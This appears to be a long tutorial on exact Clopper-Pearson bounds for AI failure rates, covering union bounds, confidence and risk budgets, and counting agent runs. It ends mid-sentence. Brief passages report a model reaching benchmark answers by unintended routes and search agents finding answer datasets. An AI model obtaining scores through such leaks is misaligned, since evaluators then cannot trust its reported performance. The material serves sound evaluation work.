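# Exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bounds on the failure rates of AI systems, and how to divide a failure budget across steps, controllers and checks

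## What a bound on a failure rate says, and the two budgets behind it

The failure rate of an AI system is the proportion of runs that fail, out of all the runs it could make under the same conditions. A developer can observe only a finite number of runs and must infer the rate from the number that fail. The Clopper-Pearson method, also called the exact binomial method, converts that count into a bound on the rate, and the bound is valid for ten runs as well as for ten thousand.

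Suppose an AI agent, a language model that works through a task on its own in a series of steps, fails in 2 of 100 test runs. The observed failure rate is 2%, but the true rate could be much higher. A system that fails 4% of the time would have two or fewer failures in almost a quarter of such tests. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the true rate is about 6.2% with 95% confidence, so 100 runs can't rule out a rate three times the observed one at that confidence level.

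One bound is rarely enough, because an agent may get several attempts at a problem, its developer may be choosing among several versions of it, and each version may include checks that an output has to pass before the system accepts it. Each of these has its own rate to bound, and each extra bound adds another chance of stating something false. A short inequality called the union bound limits the total chance that at least one of the bounds is false.

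### Trials and the binomial distribution

A trial is one independent run or case, scored as a failure or not. If each of n trials fails with the same probability p, and no trial affects another, the number of failures X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail, and the other two factors give the probability of each arrangement. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on regression testing for AI agents whose behaviour varies between runs, uses this model for repeated runs of an agent on a scenario. It counts passes where a safety evaluator would count failures, which only swaps p and 1 − p.

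The formula gives the chance of a result as good as 2 failures in 100, or better, for any true rate one cares to suppose:

| True failure rate | Chance of 2 or fewer failures in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| 2% | 68% |
| 4% | 23% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 6.2% | 5% |
| 8% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

The data are consistent with a true failure rate of 4% but would be unlikely if the rate were 10%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed is 5%.

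The upper bound U(k, n, η) is computed from k failures in n trials so that, whatever the true failure rate is, the bound falls below it with probability at most η. The lower bound L(k, n, η) lies above the true rate with probability at most η. For 2 failures in 100 trials and η = 0.05, the upper bound is 6.2% and the lower bound is about 0.36%. Each bound is one-sided and has its own 5% chance of error. For both to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be computed with η = 0.025, which raises the upper bound to about 7.0%. For most safety questions only the upper bound matters, so the one-sided bound is the better use of the data.

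The method comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, published in *Biometrika*. They showed how to use a random sample to set limits on the proportion of a population that has a certain characteristic, and included charts for looking up the limits or choosing a sample size. They argued that a single estimate is of little use without a measure of its reliability, which was traditionally a probable error or a standard error. Many evaluations of language models still report a standard error.

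### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the procedure of sampling and calculating produces a bound that holds. The system's failure rate is fixed but unknown, while the sample varies. Another 100 runs might give 0 failures or 5, which would give a different bound. The result therefore does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this system fails at most 6.2% of the time.

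In his 1937 paper, Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals, imagined that a sample had already given an interval from 1 to 2, and asked whether the true value lies in it with the stated probability. The answer, he wrote, "is obviously in the negative". He justified using such intervals by their long-run record. A statistician who always follows the procedure at 99% will be right in about 99% of cases, and these can be a thousand different problems with different unknowns rather than repetitions of one problem. This suits an evaluator who tests one AI system after another. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* also distinguishes a confidence procedure, which is random, from the interval it produces, which is fixed once observed.

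The difference matters when a reader sees only the best results. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 systems with 100 runs each, and every system has a true failure rate of 8%. The binomial formula implies that about 963 of the 95% upper bounds will lie above 8% and about 37 below it. That is within the 50 errors that 95% confidence permits, so the procedure has worked. But about 11 of the systems will have failed at most twice. Their upper bounds are all 6.2% or lower, and therefore false. A reader who sees only those 11 results will see only false bounds, each labelled "95% confidence".

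A probability about one particular system also requires a prior distribution, which sets out how likely each failure rate was before the test, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains. With a prior that makes every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the probability that the rate behind 2 failures in 100 is below 6.2% is about 95%, so the mistaken reading happens to give nearly the right figure. In the laboratory where every system fails 8% of the time, that probability is zero. The count is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart from the confidence statement alone.

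Experts make this mistake as readily as beginners. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed about 12 studies of how people read confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants in all. In the best known of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval, all of them false. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. (Researchers who later reused the questionnaire criticised its method, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the other studies found similar difficulties.)

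A bound's coverage is the fraction of repeated samples in which it holds for the true rate. This can differ from the stated confidence level because it depends on the true rate. With 100 trials, the smallest possible 95% upper bound is 2.95%, which occurs when there are no failures (Scholz, 2007, *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*). If the true rate is 2%, the bound therefore always holds, and its coverage is 100%. If the true rate is 5%, the bound misses when the sample contains zero or one failures, which happens 3.7% of the time, so its coverage is 96.3%. "Exact" means that the lowest coverage over all possible true rates equals the stated level. At other true rates, coverage is higher and the bound is looser than necessary.

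The usual error bar does not guarantee that minimum coverage. It approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve, and for 2 failures in 100 it puts the one-sided 95% upper limit at 4.3%. When the true rate is 5%, the limit calculated this way falls below it in about 12% of samples of that size, more than twice the stated 5%. If a system passes every test, the computed standard error is zero, so the error bar has no width. *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars in small evaluations of language models, finds in simulations that such intervals fall well short of their stated coverage.

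*Position* recommends the Wilson score interval, an approximation that behaves better in small samples, or Bayesian intervals. Wilson-type intervals are shorter than Clopper-Pearson intervals because their coverage can be slightly above or below the target. Scholz prefers Clopper-Pearson for accidents and rare defects, and treats its excess coverage as an additional precaution. For a single bound, either Wilson or Clopper-Pearson is defensible. Clopper-Pearson has a clearer advantage with many bounds, because the union bound needs a guaranteed cap on the error probability of each one.

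### The union bound

The union bound states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₘ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₘ)

To prove this, let N be the number of these events that happen. N is at least 1 whenever any of them happens, so the probability that at least one happens is no greater than the average value of N. That average equals the sum of the individual probabilities, because averages add whether or not the events are independent.

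The argument does not assume that the errors in the bounds are independent, so nobody has to work out how strongly they are linked. This is useful because bounds on an AI system are usually dependent. A developer may compute several of them from the same runs, so that one lucky sample makes them all too low.

By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. For 20 bounds at 95% confidence each, that sum can be as high as 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing. If the errors were independent and each bound were wrong exactly 5% of the time, at least one of the 20 would be wrong with probability 64%. If each bound instead has an error probability of at most 0.0025, all 20 hold together with probability at least 95%. The limits on the individual error probabilities can differ, as long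 as they add up to no more than 0.05. The inequality holds however the errors are related, but it can overstate the probability of an error. If all 20 bounds always failed on the same samples, the probability of any error would be at most 0.25%, but the inequality would still give a limit of 5%.

In *A Hierarchy of Risk Certificates for Representation-Based Prediction* (2026), the error probabilities allotted to the individual bounds sum to at most δ, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. This joint validity also lets a user pick the best-looking candidate from a list fixed in advance, using the same data that produced the bounds, without further correction. Reusing the data this way would otherwise be suspect, but the chosen candidate's bound holds whenever all the bounds do. The guarantee does not cover candidates that the user adds after seeing the data.

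### The confidence budget and the risk budget

Two probabilities have now appeared, and they concern different things. The confidence budget, δ, is the total probability allowed that any stated bound is wrong. The risk budget, α, is the failure rate that the people responsible are willing to tolerate in use. A complete claim about a system contains both:

*With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the system fails at a rate of at most α.*

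The calibration data, or calibration set, are trials that the developer does not use to design the system and uses only to compute bounds. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the claim this form for machine-learning models in general, and has the user choose both numbers in advance. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, such as a region that contains 90% of future observations with probability 99%.

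The sentence describes a release rule, rather than making the kind of probability statement about one system that Neyman ruled out. A developer computes U(k, n, δ) from the calibration set and releases the system only if this bound is at most α. If the system's true failure rate exceeds α, it can be released only when the bound falls below the true rate, which happens with probability at most δ. So the rule releases an unacceptable system with probability at most δ. It does not follow that a share 1 − δ of released systems is acceptable. With α set at 6.2%, for example, the 11 lucky systems from the imaginary laboratory would all be released even though their true failure rates exceed α.

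The two numbers, α and δ, can be set separately. *ThinkJev* (2026) applies the claim to a component called System 1, which may answer alone when its confidence clears a threshold. It keeps δ at 0.05 and sets α to 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, as different applications might require. α and δ are easier to confuse when they are equal. In *CP-Agent*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for programming contests, where hidden tests decide whether a solution counts. They set δ to 0.10 and also set α to 0.10 at each step. Here α means that at most one in ten of the programs the agent accepts at a given step may be wrong, an error they call false admission. δ means that there is at most a one in ten chance that any of their bounds is false. Wang and colleagues warn that the risk budget is distinct from δ, but a reader who sees "0.10" in a summary cannot tell whether it is α or δ.

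If a system has made five runs without a failure, the exact upper bound on its failure rate at δ = 0.10 is about 37%. Someone who mistakes δ for a tolerated failure rate will believe that the system fails at most one time in ten, when the data are compatible with a rate of more than one in three.

The mistake also means that an attempt to make a system safer can make it look worse. For 2 failures in 100 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.2% at δ = 0.10 and 8.1% at δ = 0.01. A manager who demands a smaller δ, believing this makes the system safer, gets a larger bound on the same system. To be wrong less often, the developer must make a weaker claim. Lowering both δ and the bound requires more trials or a better system.

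Both budgets affect the overall chance that a fresh run fails. Suppose the developer releases a version chosen with the calibration data, under a valid claim with α = δ = 0.10. With probability at least 0.90, the released version fails at most 10% of the time; otherwise it might fail every time. Averaged over the possible calibration sets, the chance that a fresh run fails is then at most 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.19. A large δ can therefore raise this chance as much as a large α, but it is much easier to overlook. How to balance the two is a matter of judgement. Scholz raises the question for very rare failures, where a δ of 5% may be far larger than the failure rate being bounded, and reported in 2007 that he knew of no research on it.

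Papers use the letter α for different quantities. It stands for the tolerated failure rate in *Learn then Test* and *CP-Agent*, for the chance that a bound misses the true value in Scholz, and for the confidence level itself in Neyman. In *AgentAssay* it is the chance of passing an agent whose true pass rate is below the required threshold, which makes it a confidence budget. The word "budget" also has more than one meaning. Angelopoulos and colleagues use "error budget" for shares of δ, while *CP-Agent* uses "risk budget" for its α. A reader therefore has to check whether a given number limits errors in the bounds or failures of the system.

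## Turning logged runs into counts that a binomial bound can use

A bound U(k, n, η) uses only two numbers from the data: the number of events k and the number of trials n. To get these counts, a developer has to decide before opening the calibration set what a trial is, what counts as a failure, which cells need a rate and exactly which controllers to run. Someone who has seen the results can easily justify definitions that make the system look better, and the binomial formula does not correct for this.

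Wang and colleagues' programming agent, CP-Agent, involves all of these decisions. Given a contest problem, it writes a C++ program, checks it, and revises it if a check fails. Each attempt at a complete program is one step, and a run has at most T = 5 steps. The agent admits the first program that passes its checks, which ends the run. The admitted program counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests, which Wang and colleagues call the hidden judge.

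There are five controllers, and each adds one component to the one before:

| Controller | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | The language model alone, which admits its first program |
| 2 | A validator that compiles the program and runs it on the problem's public tests |
| 3 | A prober that lets the model test an idea with a short program before writing the solution |
| 4 | Up to 32 generated test inputs for each problem |
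| 5 | A memory of earlier mistakes and how the agent fixed them |

Wang and colleagues split the problems by date. The 387 problems from the second half of 2024 supply the memory, the 166 from January to March 2025 form the calibration set, and the 167 from April to June 2025 form the final test set.

### What one trial is

For CP-Agent, a trial is one problem together with everything the agent does on it. A run can contain about 30 model outputs and tool calls, but they don't count as separate trials because each builds on what came before. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) also treats a whole run as the trial when testing a vendor's black-box control policies. It resets the simulator before each run and draws a new starting state and new noise, so that nothing carries over from one run to the next.

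A single step can be a trial if the developer can set it up on its own. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. A fixed strategy determines the correct position before every move and the correct move, so the researchers can pick moves at random and test the model on each one separately. CP-Agent's third step can't be set up on its own because it depends on the two programs that failed before it.

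Repeated runs of the same task are a harder case. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that stops an agent's run early if it looks likely to fail. For each agent in a text-based crafting game, they used eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, or 800 runs. A fifth of the tasks go to calibration, which gives 160 runs but only 20 tasks. If a task is too hard for the agent, all eight attempts at it may fail together. They keep all attempts at a task together when splitting the data, so no task appears in both calibration and testing, but their exact bounds still treat the attempts as independent. For a claim about new tasks, it would be safer to draw one attempt per task at random, which limits n to at most 20.

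Repeated runs are more useful if the claim concerns only the tasks on the list. If a developer draws a task from the list at random for every run, each run is an independent trial of the average failure rate on that list. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's summary of its work on statistical models for AI evaluation, calls performance on a fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". A developer has to decide which of the two the claim concerns before deciding what counts as a trial.

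### What counts as a failure

The definition of failure has to classify every trial as a success or a failure, including trials that are hard to judge. GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. If they used only the safety limit, a policy that ended every run immediately would never count as failing.

Unreadable answers need a rule too. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, counts them as failures. In one of its experiments, 756 of 1,152 attempts (65.6%) failed, including 74 with unreadable answers. Discarding those 74 would have lowered the failure rate to 63.3%.

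Cases that nobody foresaw are harder to count. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research, by unintended routes. In the single-agent test, Anthropic marked 3 such answers as incorrect. In the multi-agent test, it removed the leaks and reran the 11 affected problems, and 8 were still correct. Each score fell by 0.24 percentage points. Marking all 11 as incorrect would have lowered the multi-agent score by more than three times as much. Either rule is defensible, but a developer who wants an exact bound should choose one before seeing which answers it affects.

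The main failure of interest in CP-Agent is false admission, which is final. Treating it as final is stricter than the usual scoring on ICPC-Eval, a set of contest problems on which an agent may submit up to five programs and succeeds if any is correct. With memory switched on, CP-Agent had solved 22.0% of the problems by its first submission and 28.8% by its third. The additional 6.8% of problems count as solved under the usual scoring, but under the stopping rule each would have been a false admission because its first submission was wrong.

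### From the log to the count table

At each step of each run, the log records whether the run was active when the step began and whether the agent admitted its program. If the agent admitted the program, the log also records the judge's verdict. A wrong program counts as a false admission and a correct one as a clean success. If a check rejects the program, the step counts as neither, and the run stays active for the next step unless it has reached the limit.

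Here is an invented log of six runs of one controller, with a limit of three steps:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean success | – | – |
| B | rejected | clean success | – |
| C | false admission | – | – |
| D | rejected | rejected | clean success |
| E | rejected | false admission | – |
| F | rejected | rejected | rejected |

A dash means that the run had already stopped. Counting down each column gives the numbers that go into the bounds:

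| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active runs (n) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Admitted programs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| False admissions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean successes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reader can check the table by subtracting each step's false admissions and clean successes from its active runs. The result must equal the active runs at the next step. Run F is still active after step 3, so it counts in all three denominators and in none of the numerators.

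*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) arranges its data the same way, with one row per step until the event of interest happens or the run ends. It models the hazard, which is the probability that the event happens at a given step if it has not happened already. Wang and colleagues bound two hazards at each step, one for false admission and one for clean success.

The rate depends on the denominator. At step 2 there was one false admission among 4 active runs, among 6 runs in total, and among 2 admitted programs. The upper bounds at η = 0.05 are 75%, 58% and 97%. All three are legitimate, but they bound different rates. The first is for a run that reaches step 2, the second is for a run that is just starting, and the third is for a program that the agent has admitted at step 2. CP-Agent's risk budget α limits the third rate. Someone who needs the first rate but divides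 by 6 will state a bound that is too low.

Estimating failure rates for the checks themselves requires more labels. Wang and colleagues describe using the hidden judge in calibration only on programs that the agent has admitted, which is enough for the table above. To estimate how often a wrong program passes a check, a developer also needs verdicts on the programs that the check rejected. The agent must never see any of these verdicts, because it could use them to repair its programs.

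### Why a random denominator does no harm

The binomial formula assumes a fixed number of trials, but we can't fix in advance how many runs will be active at step 2. A different set of six problems might have left five runs active, or none. A short proof shows that the bound is still valid.

Take one controller and one step. Let q be the true rate of false admission among runs that are active at that step, N the number of active runs in the calibration set, and K the number of false admissions among them. Suppose first that N equals some particular number n. The active runs come from different, independently drawn problems, and each ends in a false admission at this step with probability q. K is therefore binomial with n trials, and the bound is wrong with probability at most η. This is true for every n, so it is also true on average:

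P(U(K, N, η) < q) = Σₙ P(N = n) · P(U(K, n, η) < q | N = n) ≤ Σₙ P(N = n) · η = η

If N is zero, Wang and colleagues set the upper bound to 1, which can't be wrong.

The runs that reach step 2 probably contain a larger share of hard problems than the runs that began, since the agent has already finished many of the easy ones. This does not bias the bound, because q is defined for the runs that reach step 2, and the same selection will take place in use. The proof does require that a run's outcome at a step not affect whether the run counts at that step. A developer who drops runs that crashed during step 2, or who keeps adding problems until the bound looks good enough, breaks this condition.

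### Dependence within a run

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier context, which violates the independence that such bounds need. This would be a sound objection to pooling the steps. The invented log has 12 active steps from six runs, with 2 false admissions, but U(2, 12, η) would treat those steps as 12 independent trials.

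The count table avoids this difficulty because a run appears at most once in each column. The bound for step 2 uses results from different problems at the same step, so it only requires the problems to be independent of each other. Run E's second program may depend on its first, however strongly. The bounds for different steps can be wrong at the same time, as can the bounds for different controllers tested on the same 166 problems, but the union bound still holds when they are.

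The paper also argues that the usual assumptions are untenable because identical instructions can lead to different plans. But independent draws from one fixed distribution also differ, and the binomial model describes this kind of variation. It would be a problem if the distribution itself changed during testing.

The same reasoning applies to the generated tests. A program that passes 32 of them should not be recorded as 32 successful trials. If the inputs had been independent random draws, 32 passes would put an upper bound of 8.9%, at η = 0.05, on the share of such inputs on which that one program fails. This share is not the probability that the program is wrong, because the judge rejects a program that fails even one hidden test.

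The tests also tend to miss the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried them on 51 wrong programs that had passed the public tests. One randomly chosen generated test exposed 37.6% of these programs on average, and 15 tests exposed 74.5%. If each test had an independent 37.6% chance of exposing any wrong program, 15 tests would have exposed 99.9%. Wang and colleagues therefore count the suite as a single check, which a program either passes or fails. The whole suite caught 40 of the 51 wrong programs, so a bound on how often a wrong program passes the suite uses k = 11 and n = 51, however many tests each suite contains.

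### Freezing the controllers and separating the data

A bound applies to the controller that produced the counts. Before calibration, Wang and colleagues write down each controller's full specification, including its prompts, sampling settings, tools and step limit. The specification also covers smaller choices, such as requiring at least 9 of 16 simple programs to agree on the expected output of a generated test.

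CP-Agent's memory has to stay fixed during calibration. If the agent stored a lesson after every problem, its result on the hundredth would depend on the previous 99, and it would no longer be the same controller that attempted the first. Wang and colleagues therefore build the memory from the 387 older problems and make it read-only. New lessons go into a log that the agent cannot consult. The memory may keep growing in ordinary use, but the agent is then a different controller from the one they calibrated. Replacing the underlying language model also changes the controller, so *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* calls for new estimates from fresh runs.

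If developers use the calibration set to choose between versions, they have to list in advance every threshold, memory or prompt they might choose, and each entry uses up part of δ. Wang and colleagues list five controllers. Ruan and colleagues search 46,656 combinations of settings, and for a formal guarantee they fix the selected combination and test it once on new data. This requires only one bound, however long the search was, but it also requires a further set of trials not used in the search. For a short list, reusing one calibration set is usually better.

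Agents that search the web can undo this separation during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* reports that, for about 3% of questions on three common benchmarks, search agents found the dataset with the correct answers. Runs can also affect one another. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* describes commercial websites that turn search queries into permanent public pages, where later runs can find them. A developer can prevent both problems by giving every run the same saved copy of the web, with the answers removed.

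## Computing the exact bound

The count table gives k and n for each cell. To compute an upper bound at level η, a developer rejects every failure rate at which k or fewer failures in n trials would be too unlikely. The bound is the highest rate that remains.

### Inverting a test

Take 2 failures in 100 trials again, with η = 0.05. The developer rejects a true rate of 8%, which would give 2 or fewer failures only 1.1% of the time, and keeps 4%, which would do so 23% of the time. Each decision is an ordinary one-sided significance test. Statisticians call it inverting the test when they apply it to every rate from 0 to 1 and keep the rates it does not reject. The upper bound is the end of the range they keep:

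U(k, n, η) = the largest p for which Pₚ(X ≤ k) ≥ η

Here X is the number of failures in n trials, and Pₚ is the probability when the true rate is p.

This definition gives a clean cut-off only if the chance of k or fewer failures keeps falling as p rises. To see that it does, imagine that a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each trial, and that the trial fails if its number is below p. Raising p can turn successes into failures but never the reverse, so k or fewer failures become less likely. As long as k is less than n, the chance falls smoothly from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1. It therefore equals η at exactly one rate, which is the solution U of

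Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = η

The lower bound comes from the opposite test, which rejects a rate if so many failures would be too unlikely:

L(k, n, η) = the smallest p for which Pₚ(X ≥ k) ≥ η

A developer can also get L by counting successes instead of failures, since k or more failures means n − k or fewer successes. This gives L(k, n, η) = 1 − U(n − k, n, η), so a program that computes U can also compute L.

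### Two failures in 100, by hand

For k = 2 and n = 100 the equation has three terms, one each for 0, 1 and 2 failures:

(1 − U)¹⁰⁰ + 100 · U · (1 − U)⁹⁹ + 4,950 · U² · (1 − U)⁹⁸ = η

No simple formula solves it, but a few guesses on a calculator come close:

| Trial value of U | 0 failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 0.21% | 1.31% | 4.14% | 5.66% |
| 6.2% | 0.17% | 1.10% | 3.59% | 4.86% |
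| 10.7% | 0.001% | 0.015% | 0.086% | 0.102% |
| 10.8% | 0.001% | 0.013% | 0.079% | 0.093% |

At η = 0.05 the total must be 5%, so U is 6.16%, between the first two rows. At η = 0.001 the total must be 0.1%, so U is just above 10.7%. The second bound has one fiftieth of the error probability of the first but is only about 1.7 times as high. Because the bound grows slowly as η shrinks, a developer can divide a confidence budget among many bounds without making each one much higher.

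### Why the bound holds

Let p be the true failure rate. A count of j failures gives a bound below p exactly when Pₚ(X ≤ j) < η, because that is when the test rejects p. Let j* be the largest such count. The bound is wrong exactly when the sample has j* or fewer failures, and the probability of this is less than η by the choice of j*. If no count meets the condition, the bound is never wrong.

The proof applies to the imaginary laboratory, whose systems all fail 8% of the time. With 100 trials, the chance of 3 or fewer failures is 3.7% and the chance of 4 or fewer is 9.0%, so j* is 3. The 95% bound is therefore wrong whenever a system has 3 or fewer failures, which is why about 37 of the laboratory's 1,000 bounds were false.

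The proof uses no approximation and holds for any n and p. It also covers the lower bound, with successes in place of failures. It assumes that the count is correct, so scoring errors need separate treatment.

### The Beta form

The random numbers in the argument above also lead to a formula that most statistical software can evaluate directly. There are k or fewer failures exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is at least p. That number has a known distribution, called the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Its density at a point x is

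n · C(n − 1, k) · xᵏ · (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

because one of the n numbers has to fall at x, k of the others below it, and the remaining n − k − 1 above it. So the chance of k or fewer failures equals the chance that a Beta-distributed number is at least p. U is the point that such a number exceeds with probability η. The same reasoning for k or more failures gives L:

U(k, n, η) = Beta⁻¹(1 − η; k + 1, n − k)

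L(k, n, η) = Beta⁻¹(η; k, n − k + 1)

Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile, the value below which a Beta-distributed number falls with probability q. For 2 failures in 100, U is 6.2%, the value that the third smallest of 100 random numbers exceeds only 5% of the time. The third smallest averages 3.0%. Scholz derives the same identity by differentiating the binomial sum, which leaves a single term after the others cancel.

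The Beta form also explains why reading the earlier 6.2% bound as a 95% probability about one system gave nearly the right figure under a prior that makes all failure rates equally likely. With that prior, the distribution of the rate after the test is Beta with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, which differs from the distribution behind U by a single success. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed.

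### Software

Bisection finds U without any statistical library. It starts with the range from 0 to 1, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that must contain the bound. Twenty steps narrow the range to less than a millionth. In Python:

```python
from math import comb

def prob_at_most(k, n, p):
    return sum(comb(n, i) * p**i * (1 - p)**(n - i)
               for i in range(k + 1))

def upper(k, n, eta):
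    if k == n:
        return 1.0
    low, high = 0.0, 1.0
    for _ in range(50):
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if prob_at_most(k, n, mid) >= eta:
            low = mid       # mid is not rejected
        else:
            high = mid      # mid is rejected
    return high

def lower(k, n, eta):
    return 1 - upper(n - k, n, eta)
```

The function returns the top of the final range, so that the tiny remaining error makes the bound too high rather than too low. With more than about 1,000 trials some of the terms can become too large for ordinary floating-point numbers, and the Beta form is the better choice:

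| Software | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| R | `qbeta(1 - eta, k + 1, n - k)` | `qbeta(eta, k, n - k + 1)` |
| Python, with `beta` from `scipy.stats` | `beta.ppf(1 - eta, k + 1, n - k)` | `beta.ppf(eta, k, n - k + 1)` |
| Excel | `BETA.INV(1 - eta, k + 1, n - k)` | `BETA.INV(eta, k, n - k + 1)` |

A Beta distribution needs two positive parameters, so a program that uses these calls must itself set U = 1 when every trial failed and L = 0 when none did. Scholz gives two values for checking an implementation, both at η = 0.05. The upper bound for 12 failures in 1,600 trials is 0.01212334, and the lower bound for 4 failures in 500 trials is 0.002737.

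### No failures, and the rule of three

When there are no failures, only the first term of the binomial sum remains, and the equation becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = η. Its solution is

U(0, n, η) = 1 − η^(1/n)

For 100 trials and η = 0.05 this gives 2.95%. For the five clean runs mentioned earlier, with η = 0.10, it gives 37%.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. It follows from the exact bound, 1 − η^(1/n), because η^(1/n) equals e^(−x) with x = ln(1/η)/n, and 1 − e^(−x) is slightly less than x when x is small. For η = 0.05, ln(1/η) is 2.996, or about 3. The rule gives 3% for 100 trials, where the exact bound is 2.95%, and 30% for 10 trials, where the exact bound is 26%. It always gives more than the exact bound, so it is safe to use at any sample size. At other levels the numerator is ln(1/η), which is about 4.6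 for η = 0.01 and 6.9 for η = 0.001.

A similar shortcut works when there are a few failures. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a NIST guide to analyzing pass-or-fail tests of detectors, approximates the binomial distribution by the Poisson distribution when events are rare. At η = 0.05, its values give upper bounds of about 4.7/n for one failure, 6.3/n for two, 7.8/n for three, 9.2/n for four and 10.5/n for five.

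When a system has had no failures in n trials, some analysts assume for the calculation that the next trial will fail, and report a failure rate of 1/(n + 1). This is a reasonable estimate but a poor upper bound. Scholz calculates that it has only about 63% confidence, and it is roughly a third of the 95% bound. After 100 runs without a failure, it gives a rate of about 1%, but a system that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

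### One side or two

Most software reports a two-sided interval by default, with η = 0.025 at each end of a 95% interval. The upper end of that interval is a valid 95% upper bound, but it is looser than the one-sided bound, which uses η = 0.05.

The one-sided 95% bounds are the two ends of the two-sided 90% interval, as Lu points out. The upper end of a two-sided interval is U(k, n, η) when the confidence level is 1 − 2η, so a developer who wants η = 0.001 needs a 99.8% interval. SciPy's `binomtest` and R's `binom.test` can also compute one-sided bounds directly: `alternative="less"` gives an interval from 0 to U, and `alternative="greater"` gives one from L to 1.

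Whether to use an upper or a lower bound depends on the purpose of the estimate. The rate of false admission needs an upper bound, while the rate of clean success and the share of wrong programs that a check catches need lower bounds. A developer should choose the side before looking at the count, because choosing afterwards amounts to using both bounds while counting the error probability of only one.

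### Why the bound is cautious

The number of failures in 100 trials can take only 101 values, so there are only 101 possible upper bounds. At η = 0.05, the three lowest are 2.95%, 4.66% and 6.16%. If the true rate is just above 2.95%, the bound is wrong only when there are no failures, which happens almost 5% of the time. As the true rate rises towards 4.66%, seeing no failures becomes less likely, and the chance of a wrong bound falls to 0.85%. Just above 4.66%, a single failure also gives a wrong bound, so the chance jumps back to almost 5%. A graph of this chance against the true rate has a sawtooth shape, with peaks that never exceed 5%.

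Thulin found that this caution puts the one-sided exact bound about 1/(2n) further from the true rate, on average, than good approximate bounds. With 100 trials, that is half a percentage point. A two-sided exact interval is about 1/n wider than the usual approximate ones, almost regardless of the true rate or the confidence level. The exact method therefore needs more trials to reach the same width. For a system with a 5% failure rate, an evaluator needs 329 trials to get an exact 95% interval that is 5 percentage points wide on average. The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative, needs about 40 fewer.

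The exact bound is the lowest one-sided upper bound that keeps to its stated error probability, among methods that compute the bound from the count and never give a lower bound for more failures. Suppose another such method gives a bound below U(k, n, η) for some count k, and take a true rate between the two. That method's bound is then too low whenever there are k or fewer failures. Because the true rate is below U(k, n, η), the chance of k or fewer failures is greater than η, the stated error probability.

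A two-sided interval can be made somewhat shorter than Clopper-Pearson by dividing the error unequally between its ends, but the alternatives have odd properties. For example, the 90% Blyth-Still-Casella interval, the shortest exact interval, is not always contained in the 95% one. Correcting an approximate method until it meets the coverage guarantee does not help much either. Thulin widened the Jeffreys interval until its coverage never fell below 95% over the rates considered. In one comparison, with a true rate of 50% and a target width of 4 percentage points, the Clopper-Pearson interval needed 186 fewer trials than the corrected Jeffreys interval.

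### The case for approximate intervals

Many statisticians nevertheless consider the exact method too cautious, and two recent studies of AI evaluation agree. *Position* used simulated benchmarks to compare how often each method's intervals contained the true success rate. It drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals based on a normal curve contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and at smaller sizes they did so less often. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated levels at every size. *Position* therefore prefers them to Clopper-Pearson, which it calls overly conservative.

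The Wilson interval inverts a test as well, but it replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. Unlike the usual error bar, it computes the standard error from the rate under test rather than from the observed rate, so it does not shrink to nothing after a perfect score. Its limits are

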